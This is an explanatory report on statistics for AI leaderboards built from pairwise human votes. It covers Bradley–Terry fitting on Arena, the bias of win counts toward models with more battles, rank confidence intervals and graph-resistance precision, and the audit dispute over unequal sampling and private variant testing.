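# Confidence intervals for model ranks on AI leaderboards built from pairwise votes

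## How pairwise votes become scores and ranks

Some leaderboards rank AI models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A statistical model turns the votes into one score per AI model, and the leaderboard lists the AI models from highest score to lowest. The votes are a sample of those that people might have cast, so the scores and the ranks based on them have some error. A confidence interval for a rank is a range of ranks, such as third to eighth, meant to contain the AI model's true rank with a stated probability.

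Arena is the best-known leaderboard of this kind. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) traces it to a 2023 research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was first called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, and now belongs to the company Arena Intelligence. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

Its ranks matter because developers and their customers use them. The platform's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), noted that leading developers cited the leaderboard widely. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the platform, describes it as the go-to ranking for the most capable systems. Investors value that position too, and in October 2026 they put $200 million into the company at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

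### From a prompt to a table of wins

Each data point is a battle, in which a person votes between two models' answers to the same prompt. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that the user types any prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the models' names appear only after the user votes. Votes from people who already know the names do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. If the user continues the chat, the site draws two new models for the next answer. Both receive the winning answer from the previous round as context, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, so consecutive battles in one chat are not quite independent, although the usual statistics assume they are.

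A user who prefers neither model can press "tie" or "both are bad". Ties are common enough that when Arena leaves them out, one leading model's vote count falls by about a quarter, from 84,375 to 64,350. The platform has long counted a tie as half a win and half a loss for each model. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the research group that first ran the site, explains this rule. A "both are bad" vote also doesn't show which model is better, but analysts do not all score it as a tie. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of one of the platform's public datasets, scores a tie as 0.5 and a "both are bad" vote as 0, the same as a loss.

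The votes from many battles form a table with one row for each pair of models compared. Here is an invented example for three models.

| Pair | Battles | Votes for the first | Votes for the second | Ties | Wins of the first, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| B and C | 400 | 200 | 120 | 80 | 240 |
| A and C | 0 | – | – | – | – |

The comparison count is the number of battles for a pair or for a single model. The pair A and B has a count of 100, and model B has a count of 500. Real tables are much larger and just as uneven. Arena's 427 models form 90,951 possible pairs, so its 9.2 million votes average about 100 per pair, but a pair has no votes if Arena retired one model before adding the other.

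### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from this table to a single list, Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. It gives each model i a score s_i and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of beating the other. A lead of one unit raises the higher-scoring model's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two units raises it to about 88%. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also gives an equivalent form, in which each model has a positive strength, exp(s_i), and the odds that one model beats another equal the ratio of their strengths.

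Fitting means choosing the scores under which the recorded votes are most probable. If i and j have met n_ij times and i has won w_ij of those battles, the fit maximises the sum, over all pairs, of

w_ij · log P(i beats j) + (n_ij − w_ij) · log P(j beats i)

In the invented table A wins 60% of its battles against B, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and B does equally well against C. The fitted scores reproduce both figures. They also supply a forecast for the pair that never met: the odds multiply to 2.25 to 1, so A should beat C about 69% of the time. (A bare count of wins would put A last, with 60 against 280 for B and 160 for C, only because A fought the fewest battles.)

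Arena does not publish s_i as it stands. It stretches the scores and adds 1,000 so that they resemble chess ratings, a change that Arena describes as "purely cosmetic". The scale comes from the Elo system, the chess rating method that the site used at first. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces code from the platform's own notebook, with a starting rating of 1,000, a scale of 400 and powers of ten where the formula above has powers of e. One unit of s is therefore worth 400/ln 10, or about 173.7 Arena points, and in points the model reads:

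P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400))

A model with a 70-point lead should win about 60% of battles, counting each tie as half a win, because 10^−0.175 is about 0.668 and 1/1.668 is about 0.60. In a full table of the text leaderboard from late 2026, Arena gave the first model 1526 points and the model in 70th place 1456. The 70th model should therefore still win about 40% of its battles against the first.

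The site dropped Elo in December 2023. Elo updates a rating after every game, which gives recent games more weight. This makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but LMSYS argued that most AI models stay fixed after release. The site also has the whole record of votes, so it can fit all the scores at once and ignore the order of the votes. The new ratings were more stable, and their confidence intervals described the error better. LMSYS acknowledged that a model may not stay fixed, because a company can change it behind its public interface without telling anyone.

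The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 50 points to every model's score leaves all the predicted win rates unchanged, so the votes cannot determine the overall level of the scores. The analyst has to set that level by convention, for instance by fixing one model's score at zero or making all the scores sum to zero. A rating of 1526 is therefore informative only when compared with another rating from the same fit.

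The other consequence is that models can be ranked together only if battles link them, directly or through other models. The battles form a graph, with a dot for each model and a line between any two that have met. If the graph falls into two separate pieces, raising every score in one piece by the same amount changes no prediction about a pair that has met, so the votes can't be used to compare the two groups. Fang and colleagues therefore call a connected graph necessary for a global ranking. Not every pair has to meet. Vicuna 13B, a 2023 model still on the list, has presumably never faced Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader in November 2026, but a chain of opponents links them. Even with a connected graph, the fit can fail if a model has won all its battles, because raising its score always improves the fit and so it has no finite best score. With thousands of votes per model, this hardly ever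 happens.

The Bradley–Terry model is also a considerable simplification, since it describes 90,951 pairwise win probabilities with 426 free numbers. It cannot represent cycles in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. *Chatbot Arena* therefore defines a model's true score as the value that the fit would return with unlimited votes spread evenly over all pairs, whether or not the Bradley–Terry formula holds exactly. In the rest of this report, error means distance from that true score.

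### Ranks, and two ways of being right about them

A score interval is a confidence interval for one model's score, computed without regard to the other models. Arena prints it as a margin after the score. In the table from late 2026, the first model had 4,273 votes and a score of 1526±10, and the sixth had 84,375 votes and a score of 1503±3. The example code LMArena published with its ranking software sets the confidence level at 95%.

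A model's true rank is one plus the number of models whose true score is strictly higher. Two models that tie for best both have true rank 1, and the next has true rank 3. A rank therefore depends on every score in the table, and it changes in jumps even when scores change smoothly.

A small change in score affects a model's rank more when many other models have similar scores. In the same table, the third model had 1511 points and its neighbours had 1522 and 1507, so a change of three points in either direction would have left it third. The model in 41st place had 1474. Three points more would have lifted it to about 33rd, and three points fewer would have dropped it to about 50th, because the 18 models from 33rd to 50th place were all within five points of one another. Three points correspond to less than half a percentage point of win rate and are less than the 41st-place model's margin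 of error, which was ±4 after 64,116 votes.

The number of votes needed to tell two models apart rises steeply as the gap between their scores shrinks. Suppose two models meet only each other, with no ties, and the goal is a 95% interval for the win rate that just excludes one half. If the true gap is 70 points, fewer than a hundred battles will typically be enough. A five-point gap takes about 18,500 battles, and a one-point gap about 460,000. On 22 November 2026, a single point separated the top two models in the software and IT services category (Arena, 2026). If two models are exactly equal, no number of votes will settle their order. Their estimated scores will almost never coincide, so a list that gives each model its own place will keep putting one below the other, even though their true rank is the same and the score estimates steadily improve with more votes.

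It therefore makes sense to report a rank interval, a range of ranks meant to contain a model's true rank with a stated probability. Arena publishes its own range, the rank spread, which it derives from the overlaps between score intervals. When a table holds many rank intervals, the stated probability can mean two different things.

Marginal coverage applies to one model at a time. If a reader picks a model before seeing the results, its 95% marginal interval will contain its true rank in 95% of repetitions of the whole exercise. With 95% simultaneous coverage, the intervals for all models in the table will contain their true ranks together in 95% of repetitions.

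When each interval in a table has 95% marginal coverage, the chance that all of them are right can be far below 95%. With 45 models, each interval misses with probability 0.05, so the expected number of misses is 45 × 0.05 = 2.25. If we assume for now that the errors are independent, the chance that all 45 intervals are right is 0.95^45, or about 10%. Each interval still has its stated coverage, but a reader who takes the table as a whole to be 95% reliable has badly misread it. With 427 models, the expected number of misses rises to about 21, and the chance of having none is practically zero.

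Intervals on a real leaderboard are not independent, because all the scores come from one fit and each rank depends on the other models' scores. This dependence does not change the expected number of misses, since averages add up whether or not the errors are related, but it does change the 10% chance that all 45 intervals are right. If misses tended to occur together, most leaderboards would have none and a few would have many, and the chance that all 45 intervals are right could in principle be as high as 95%. It could also be lower than 10%. Marginal coverage alone does not determine this chance for a given leaderboard.

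## Why win counts favour models that are compared more often

The simplest way to rank models from a table of battles is to count wins. This needs no statistical model and almost no computing time, and it works well if every pair of models has been compared equally often. But when some models have twenty times as many battles as others, a win count largely reflects how often each model appeared.

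### Two rules called Copeland

Two different counting rules are named after A. H. Copeland, who described a pairwise voting method in 1951. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, use the name for the total number of battles won. They note that this is a special case of the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot. Others use "Copeland" for the number of opponents a model has beaten in a majority of their battles. Under that rule, a model gets one point for beating an opponent, whether by 51 to 49 or 90 to 10.

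Both rules favour models with more battles. Suppose model D has won 5,000 of its 10,000 battles and model E has won 700 of its 1,000, against the same mix of opponents. E is clearly better, but D has far more total wins. Arena's real battle counts are even more uneven. On its late-2026 text leaderboard, the first model had 4,273 battles and the sixth had about twenty times as many. Even if the first had won every battle, the sixth would have passed it in total wins by winning just over 5% of its own.

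Counting beaten opponents has a similar problem. A model that has been compared with 12 opponents can score at most 12, so a model compared with 60 needs to beat only 13 of them to rank higher. More battles against each opponent also affect the count. A model with a 55% chance of winning each battle against an opponent has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 battles, and is almost certain to win most of 1,001. Extra battles against the same opponents therefore tend to raise the count of a model that is better than most of them and lower the count of a model that is worse than most.

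### When counting wins works

Shah and Wainwright nevertheless prove that total wins are close to the best possible basis for a ranking, under one assumption about which pairs meet. They consider n items and write M_ij for the chance that item i beats item j. These chances need not follow the Bradley–Terry formula or any other. An item's true score is its chance of beating an item drawn at random from the whole set:

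τ_i = (1/n) · Σ_j M_ij

The assumption is that every pair of models gets r opportunities to meet, and each opportunity leads to a battle with the same probability p. Every pair therefore has the same expected number of battles, r·p.

Suppose the aim is to find the best k items, and let Δ be the gap in true score between the item in place k and the next one down. If

Δ ≥ 8 · √(log n / (n·p·r))

then the k items with the most wins are the true best k, except with a probability of at most 1/n¹⁴. Shah and Wainwright also prove a limit that applies to every method. If the gap may be as small as one seventh of the same square root, then for any method there are cases in which it picks the wrong set at least one time in seven. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 56, so "optimal" here describes how the required gap shrinks as battles accumulate. The guarantee itself is quite cautious: with 427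 items and 100 battles for every pair, it needs a gap of about 9.5 percentage points.

Counting did well in their simulations, where the goal was to find the best 125 of 500 items. The rival method, Spectral MLE, assumes the Bradley–Terry model. When one item violated that model by always beating the top 125 and always losing to everything else, Spectral MLE failed to find the top 125, but counting still found them. Counting was also roughly 100,000 times faster.

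The proof shows where equal exposure comes in. It compares an item a from the true top k with an item b from outside it. Because every pair expects r·p battles, a's expected lead in wins is r·p·Σ_z (M_az − M_bz), which is at least r·p·n·Δ. A standard result, Bernstein's inequality, then shows that chance is very unlikely to wipe out a lead of that size. If the pairs have different comparison counts, n_az and n_bz, there is no common factor r·p to take outside the sum. Leaving aside the battles between a and b themselves, the expected lead becomes

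Σ_z n_az·(M_az − M_bz) + Σ_z (n_az − n_bz)·M_bz

The first sum reflects how much better a is. The second depends on how many more battles a has had, and it can be large and negative. With E as a and D as b, the first sum is 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 and the second is −9,000 × 0.5 = −4,500, so E trails by 4,300 wins. With ten times as many battles in the same proportions, E would trail by 43,000 wins, and the wrong order would be even more certain.

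The assumption allows comparison counts to vary by chance, but only a little. With 427 models and an average of 100 battles per pair, a model's total would typically fall within about half a percent of 42,600, whereas totals on Arena vary twentyfold. Shah and Wainwright leave open the case in which only specific pairs meet, which is usual on a public leaderboard.

### Correcting for the number of battles

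One obvious fix is to subtract losses from wins. Chebotarev and Shamis, in *From Incomplete Preferences to Ranking via Optimization*, call this difference the Copeland index, a third meaning for the name. Another fix is to divide wins by battles. The example below applies both fixes to D, E and a third invented model, F.

| Model | Battles | Wins | Wins minus losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
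| D | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 50% |
| E | 1,000 | 700 | 400 | 70% |
| F | 10,000 | 5,500 | 1,000 | 55% |

Subtracting losses from wins puts E above D, as it should, but it also puts F above E. On average, each extra battle raises the score of a model that wins more than half its battles and lowers the score of one that wins less than half. Wins minus losses therefore exaggerates the strengths and weaknesses of the models with the most battles.

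The win rate gives the right order here. It does not systematically favour models with many battles, though it is much noisier for models with few. A model that has won 8 of its first 10 battles will top many lists, and a confidence interval would show how uncertain that win rate is.

A more serious weakness of the win rate is that it depends on a model's opponents. Suppose two models, G and H, each have 1,000 battles, split in different proportions between the same strong opponent and the same weak one.

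| Model | Wins against the strong opponent | Wins against the weak opponent | Overall win rate | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 40 of 100 | 720 of 900 | 76% | 60% |
| H | 405 of 900 | 85 of 100 | 49% | 65% |

H has the higher win rate against each opponent (45% to 40%, and 85% to 80%), yet G's overall rate is 27 points higher because most of G's battles were against the weaker opponent. Averaging each model's win rates over opponents correctly ranks H above G. This average estimates the same true score τ that Shah and Wainwright use, but only if every model has met every opponent. It also gives a win rate from three battles as much weight as one from 3,000. If two models have met different opponents, their averages again measure performance on different tasks.

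### Equal records against unequal opponents

A small example from Chebotarev and Shamis, *Preference fusion when the number of alternatives exceeds two*, shows that no correction to a model's own record can solve this last problem. Nine judges compare four alternatives, and each judge knows only two of them. Three judges prefer alternative 1 to 2, three consider 1 and 3 equal, and three consider 2 and 4 equal. Nobody has compared 3 with 4.

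Alternatives 3 and 4 each have a record of three ties, so they score the same on total wins, wins minus losses, win rate and the average over opponents. But alternative 3 tied with an alternative that beat 4's opponent three times, so it is reasonable to rank 3 higher.

Chebotarev and Shamis use this example to prove a more general result. Suppose a method scores each judge's answers separately, adds up the scores, and treats all judges and all alternatives alike. Then 3 and 4 must get the same total. If the method also gives credit for stronger opponents, equal totals for 3 and 4 imply that 1 and 2 are equally strong, which contradicts the three judges who preferred 1. Therefore no such method can properly account for opponents' strength when some comparisons are missing.

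The inference about 3 and 4 assumes that the votes are the only evidence. Chebotarev and Shamis give a counterexample in which the four alternatives are chess players, with 4 the world champion and the others students. Player 2 then deserves great credit for three draws with the champion, and the order 4, 2, 1, 3 makes sense even though 2 lost to 1 three times. That order also satisfies the rule that credit should depend on opponents' strength, because strength is measured by the ranking itself. They suggest a further condition to exclude this order.

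*An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (Csató, 2018) proves that no scoring method is both self-consistent and independent of irrelevant matches. A method is self-consistent if it ranks one item above another whenever the first has better results against equally strong opponents, or equal results against stronger ones, with strength measured by the method's own scores. It is independent of irrelevant matches if the order of two items never depends on battles in which neither took part. A method that takes opponents into account self-consistently must therefore give up this independence.

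The proof needs only four players. W meets X, X meets Y, Y meets Z and Z meets W, once each. Z beats Y, and the other three matches are draws.

- W and Y have both met X and Z. W drew twice and Y lost once, so a self-consistent method ranks W above Y. By the same reasoning it ranks Z above X, since both have met W and Y.
- W and X have two draws each. Suppose the method ranks X level with W or higher. The order is then Z, X, W, Y, perhaps with X and W level. W drew with X and Z, while X drew with W and Y, so W has equal results against stronger opponents and should rank above X. This is a contradiction, so W must rank above X.
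- Now let Y beat Z instead. The same argument in mirror image puts X above W.

The only new result is from a match that neither W nor X played, yet their order has changed, so a self-consistent method must violate independence.

Every player in this example has two matches, so the conflict comes from the missing pairs and would remain even if a leaderboard gave every model the same number of battles. It disappears when all pairs have met equally often, because wins minus losses then satisfies both independence and self-consistency. On incomplete data it satisfies only independence. Csató considers self-consistency harder to dispute than independence. He cites Swiss-system chess tournaments as a case where counting points goes wrong, because players with weaker opponents collect the same points more easily.

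Pooling votes can also change the order of two models, so that A ranks above B in each of two separate sets of votes but not in the combined data. Of the six methods Csató (2015) examined in *On the additivity of preference aggregation methods*, only ranking by wins minus losses always avoids this. He also cites the statistician H. A. David's 1987 remark that no ranking is entirely satisfactory when the number of comparisons per item varies appreciably.

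### Rank intervals for counting rules

In *Ranking with Confidence*, Zhang (2026) combines a repair of this kind with confidence intervals for the ranks. Zhang argues that Copeland-type methods penalise items with fewer observed comparisons by assigning them fewer wins. The examples above show this for both total wins and opponents beaten.

Zhang's data are lists. Several rankers each put the same N items in order, and behind each list Zhang assumes a set of random quality values X_1 to X_N. He ranks items by the probability that one value exceeds another, because averages can mislead. In his example, restaurant B has a higher average rating than restaurant A, 1.80 against 1.70, thanks to a few exceptional visits, but A is better on 56% of occasions. He proposes two criteria:

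s_i = Σ_k P(X_k ≤ X_i)

t_i = the number of items k for which P(X_k ≤ X_i) > 1/2

The sum s_i depends on how often i beats each rival, while t_i depends only on whether i beats each rival more than half the time. When every ranker has ranked every item, ordering by s_i gives the Borda ranking, and ordering by t_i gives the Copeland majority ranking, except that it treats ties differently. Zhang says that nobody had specifically pointed out the Borda link before. But in 2015 Shah and Wainwright used a score τ_i that is essentially s_i divided by n, and they described counting wins as a form of Borda.

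The two criteria can rank different items first. In one of Zhang's simulated cases, the tenth item has the highest mean quality, but its quality varies widely. It beats every other item more than half the time, so it comes first by t_i. The ninth item, whose quality varies less, comes first by s_i because it beats the weaker items more reliably, scoring 9.06 to the tenth item's 8.59.

For missing data, Zhang estimates each pairwise probability only from the rankers who ranked both items. This is again the average over opponents, and it removes the penalty for missing entries as long as every pair has at least one ranker in common. If a pair has none, the estimate would divide by zero. The R code printed with the paper leaves the probability at 0 in both directions, which counts as a certain loss for both items. An item that has met only 12 opponents can then score at most 12 points from them,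 as under the Copeland rule. Many pairs on Arena have never met, so this code would bring back the bias the paper is meant to remove. It would also leave alternatives 3 and 4 tied in the four-alternative example.

Zhang builds the rank intervals in three steps, which he calls the Worst-Best Rank method:

1. Compute a confidence interval for each s_i from a normal approximation. To get 95% simultaneous coverage for N items, allow each interval an error probability of 0.05/N. (This is the Bonferroni correction, which works because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances.)
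2. Set an item's best rank at one plus the number of items whose whole interval lies above its own.
3. Set its worst rank at N minus the number of items whose whole interval lies below its own.

If every score interval contains the true score, every ordering that these steps rely on is correct, so every rank interval contains the true rank. Covering all the true scores at once requires wider intervals. With 24 items, each score interval extends about 3.08 standard errors either side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% interval.

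Zhang also offers narrower intervals for one item at a time. The method divides the 5% error allowance between the item and its rivals, tries several divisions, and keeps the one that gives the shortest interval. Each division would be valid if fixed in advance, but choosing one after seeing the data can push coverage below 95%. The printed code also uses one-sided cut-offs for two-sided intervals, which doubles the error allowance to 10%.

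In simulations with ten items, the simultaneous intervals based on s_i reached their stated coverage when there were at least ten rankers. With fewer rankers and missing data, their coverage was lower than stated. The intervals based on t_i covered the true ranks more often than stated, but were wider.

The real example uses 13 experts' rankings of 24 American football quarterbacks from week 12 of the 2014 season, with 7 of the 312 entries missing. The top five simultaneous intervals are:

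| Player | Estimated rank | 95% simultaneous rank interval |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Luck | 1 | 1–2 |
| Aaron Rodgers | 2 | 1–3 |
| Peyton Manning | 3 | 2–6 |
| Tom Brady | 4 | 3–8 |
| Tony Romo | 5 | 4–8 |

Most of the others fall into a wide middle group whose intervals overlap. The one-at-a-time intervals are narrower and put Luck alone in first place, but Zhang does not claim significance from them because a ranking involves all the players at once.

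He does misread one pair, calling Luck and Manning statistically indistinguishable because both of their rank intervals include second place. Rank intervals can overlap even when the order of two items is settled. Luck's worst rank of 2 means that all but one of the other players' score intervals lie wholly below his. The exception must be Rodgers, whose best rank of 1 means that no interval lies wholly above his own. Manning's score interval therefore lies wholly below Luck's, and the two are a resolved pair, meaning that the data establish their order at the chosen error level.

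Zhang also compares the rankings with the experts' lists. The ranking by s_i has the smallest sum of squared differences, 2,588, against 2,590 for a Bayesian model, 2,622 for the ranking by t_i and 2,634 for a Borda ranking from an earlier study. This is weak evidence for the ranking by s_i, because ordering players by their average rank always gives the smallest possible sum when the data are complete, and here they nearly are.

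Zhang describes the approach in his abstract as the first to formally quantify uncertainty in classical deterministic rankings. Rank intervals in general are older. Fan, Lou, Wang and Yu built simultaneous rank intervals in *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (2022), using scores fitted by maximum likelihood, and in *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons* (2023), using scores from a spectral method. In both papers, they derive the rank intervals from simultaneous intervals for differences between scores. Zhang cites both papers, a 2009 paper on intervals for population ranks, and his own 2014 work with colleagues on ranking US states and counties by age-adjusted rates.

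The claim may still hold for Borda and Copeland rankings specifically. The step is fairly small for Borda, because a Borda score is an average over rankers and has an ordinary standard error. "Formal" is too strong for Copeland, because Zhang acknowledges that his estimate of t_i is biased and that the normal approximation generally fails for it. He therefore relies on an inflated variance and on simulations.

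### What carries over to Arena

Arena fits Bradley–Terry scores, so the bias of raw win counts does not carry over. At the fitted scores, each model's actual wins equal the wins that the model predicts from its opponents and comparison counts:

wins of i = Σ_j n_ij · P(i beats j)

Extra battles add to both sides of this equation. D won 5,000 of 10,000 battles and E won 700 of 1,000, so E gets the higher score if they faced the same opponents. The equation accounts for the opponents' strength through P. For the table with G and H, the fit puts H about 44 Arena points ahead, although G's overall win rate is much higher.

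Chebotarev and Shamis list Bradley–Terry among four methods that satisfy a slightly stronger version of self-consistency whenever the fit has finite scores. By Csató's theorem, Bradley–Terry therefore cannot also satisfy independence of irrelevant matches. In his four-player example, W and X drew their only match. When Z beats Y, the fitted order is Z, W, X, Y, and W has a predicted chance of about 64% of beating X. X has that advantage over W when Y beats Z instead. Votes between two models on Arena can likewise change which of two other models ranks higher.

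## What unequal vote counts do to Bradley–Terry scores

Playing more battles does not directly raise a model's Bradley–Terry score, but unequal vote counts still affect the scores. They make some scores much more precise than others. If people's preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the counts also influence the fitted values themselves, and collecting more votes does not fix this.

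### Precision and the graph of battles

The votes determine the scores precisely if the fit gets much worse when the scores move away from their best values. Statisticians measure this with the information matrix, which holds the second derivatives of the log-likelihood with their signs reversed. Writing p_ij for the probability that i beats j, its entries are:

L_ij = −n_ij · p_ij · (1 − p_ij) for two different models i and j

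L_ii = Σ_j n_ij · p_ij · (1 − p_ij)

This matrix is the Laplacian of the weighted graph of battles, in which the edge between models i and j has weight n_ij · p_ij · (1 − p_ij). The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for two equal models, 0.24 for models 70 points apart and about 0.08 for models 400 points apart, so a battle between models 400 points apart carries about a third as much information as a battle between equals.

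The same matrix describes an electrical circuit in which each line is a wire and its weight is the wire's conductance, the reciprocal of its resistance. If one unit of current enters at i and leaves at j, the voltage between them equals the effective resistance of the whole network:

R_ij = (e_i − e_j)ᵀ L⁺ (e_i − e_j)

Here e_i is a vector with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere, and L⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of L, which has no ordinary inverse because the votes determine only differences between scores. In large samples, R_ij is also the variance of the estimated difference between the two scores. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove that for a pair chosen in advance, the error in the estimated difference, divided by √R_ij, approaches a standard normal distribution if the graph is well enough connected. *Graph Resistance and Learning from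 Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) had already identified the square root of the resistance as the property of the graph that governs the error.

This makes small cases easy to work out, because resistances in series add up, as do conductances in parallel. For example, three nearly equal models might have 10,000 votes between A and B, 400 between B and C, none between A and C, and no ties. The conductances are 2,500 and 100, so the resistances are 0.0004 and 0.01. The standard error of the difference between A's and B's scores is √0.0004 = 0.02, or about 3.5 Arena points. A and C are connected only through B, so their resistance is 0.0004 + 0.01 = 0.0104, and the standard error of their difference is about 17.7 points.

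| Battles | Standard error, A minus B | Standard error, A minus C |
|---|---|---|
| A–B 10,000, B–C 400 | 3.5 points | 17.7 points |
| The same, plus 10,000 more A–B | 2.5 points | 17.5 points |
| The same as the first row, plus 400 A–C | 3.4 points | 12.4 points |

Ten thousand more battles between A and B barely improve the estimate of the score gap between A and C, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 400 battles between B and C. Four hundred direct battles between A and C help far more, because they provide a second estimate of that gap about as precise as the one through B.

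Adding battles anywhere in the graph never increases the resistance between any two models, which physicists call Rayleigh's monotonicity principle. Even battles against models that have left the leaderboard can therefore help to place the models that remain. Arena has included them in its displayed vote totals since 5 August 2025 for this reason, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Such battles help only if they lie on a path between the two models being compared. If a fourth model had met only B, its battles would add nothing to the comparison of A with C.

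Resistance captures only part of the error. The error bound from Han and colleagues also has a term that depends on how well connected the whole graph is, and they describe a design in which this term can be the larger of the two. In that design, two hub models each meet all the others many times, while the others meet only the hubs. The resistance between the hubs is tiny, but every other model's score rests on relatively few battles, which adds to the error in the difference between the hubs' scores. On a leaderboard where most models have thousands of battles against many opponents, the extra term should be small.

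### A rule of thumb for one model's interval

Suppose a model has N battles, spread over many opponents of about its own strength. Its wires then have a total conductance of N/4. For well-connected graphs in which each pair meets at most once, Han and colleagues show that the resistance between two models is close to the sum of the reciprocals of their comparison counts. Allowing for the factor p(1 − p) = 1/4, the variance of a score difference is about

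4/N_i + 4/N_j

so each model contributes 4/N of its own. The square root is 2/√N, which is 347/√N in Arena points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% score interval of about

±681/√N points

With 1,000 battles the margin is ±21.5 points, and with 10,000 it is ±6.8. Halving the margin takes four times as many battles.

When two models have very different vote counts, most of the uncertainty in the difference between their scores comes from the model with fewer votes. In early September 2026, the second model on Arena's text leaderboard had 72,099 votes, and the third, a newcomer, had 2,906. Their scores were one point apart, but by the formula above, the 95% margin for the difference is ±12.9 points. The newcomer's margin alone is ±12.6. More votes on the second model would do almost nothing to settle their order unless they came from matchups with the newcomer.

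The margin for a single score also depends on how the analyst sets the scale's reference level. In the three-model example, with 10,000 battles between A and B and 400 between B and C, fixing A's score gives B a margin of ±6.8 points and C a margin of ±34.7. Fixing C's score instead gives A ±34.7 and B ±34.0. The data and the margins for differences between scores are the same in both cases. Fang and colleagues cite a recommendation to make the scores sum to zero, because this minimises the variance. The ±681/√N rule assumes a reference level like this, which adds almost no error of its own.

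### Why some models collect more votes

New models have had less time to collect votes than older ones, and retired models stop collecting them. The platform's rule for choosing which two models to compare next adds to these differences. In the platform's founding paper, LMSYS reported that it deliberately sent more votes to pairs of similar strength, whose order was harder to determine. The company later explained in LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025) that users wanted frequent access to the best models and early access to new ones, so it showed both more often.

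How much more often became a public dispute in April 2025 with *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of 243 models from 42 providers, based on about two million battles. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the platform, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models seemed to get few battles. They defined a model's sampling rate as the percentage of a day's battles in which it took part, and recorded the highest rate that any model from each provider reached:

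| Provider | Highest daily sampling rate, January–March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google | 34% |
| OpenAI | 34% |
| xAI | 22.0% |
| Meta | 17.9% |
| Reka | 3.3% |

For scale, a uniform rule with 60 models in rotation would put each of them in 3.3% of battles.

These maximum rates probably overstate the usual ones. They come from about 5,800 battles that the researchers collected from the site over three months. If those battles were spread evenly, there were about 65 a day, and a model with a steady rate of 20% would reach about 32% on its highest day by chance alone. But chance cannot explain a tenfold gap between providers. LMArena confirmed in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, and added that the biggest labs often have several of the best.

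The two sides also disagreed about the share of open models, whose weights anyone can download. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8%, which left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, and put the share at 40.9%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts open-weight models at 29.7% of the data and fully open-source ones at 8.9%, or 38.6% together. That is close to LMArena's number, although LMArena appears to count battles that involve an open model, which is a slightly different measure.

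The audit had a stronger case on retired models. It found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while the official list of retired models had 47 names. Of the 205, 64% were open-weight or open-source. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly, and has recorded them in a public list since 15 June 2025 under its *Chatbot Arena Policy*.

A developer whose models are sampled more often also gets more user prompts, which it can train on. In an experiment for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by an AI, so the result does not show a gain on the live leaderboard. The objection is fair, though a test built from Arena prompts is still a reasonable place to look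 for such an effect.

The audit's best-known finding is that providers could test several variants privately and choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 before launching Llama 4. Because scores are noisy, picking the highest favours variants that got lucky. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena answered that the two score intervals overlap. They do, since the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, but a provider still gains by publishing the higher score.

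The gain from privately testing several variants and publishing the best depends on the number of votes. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each. It dismissed a simulated gain of 100 points on the grounds that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. The rule of thumb gives a result close to LMArena's estimate. With 3,000 votes the standard error is 6.3 points, and the best of 50 identical variants should score about 14 points too high, which is still enough to pass many models where scores are close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses theory and simulations calibrated to Arena data to work out when submitting near-copies is advantageous. Since September 2025, Arena has labelled the scores of models it first tested anonymously "preliminary" until enough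 new votes arrive after release.

The sampling policy has changed little. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, describes public models as typically having an equal chance of selection, with adjustments such as "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models". A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the adjustments but drops the examples. At least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one. Arena lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes. At 1,000 votes, the rule of thumb still gives a margin of about ±21 points.

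### When the sampling rule changes the ranking

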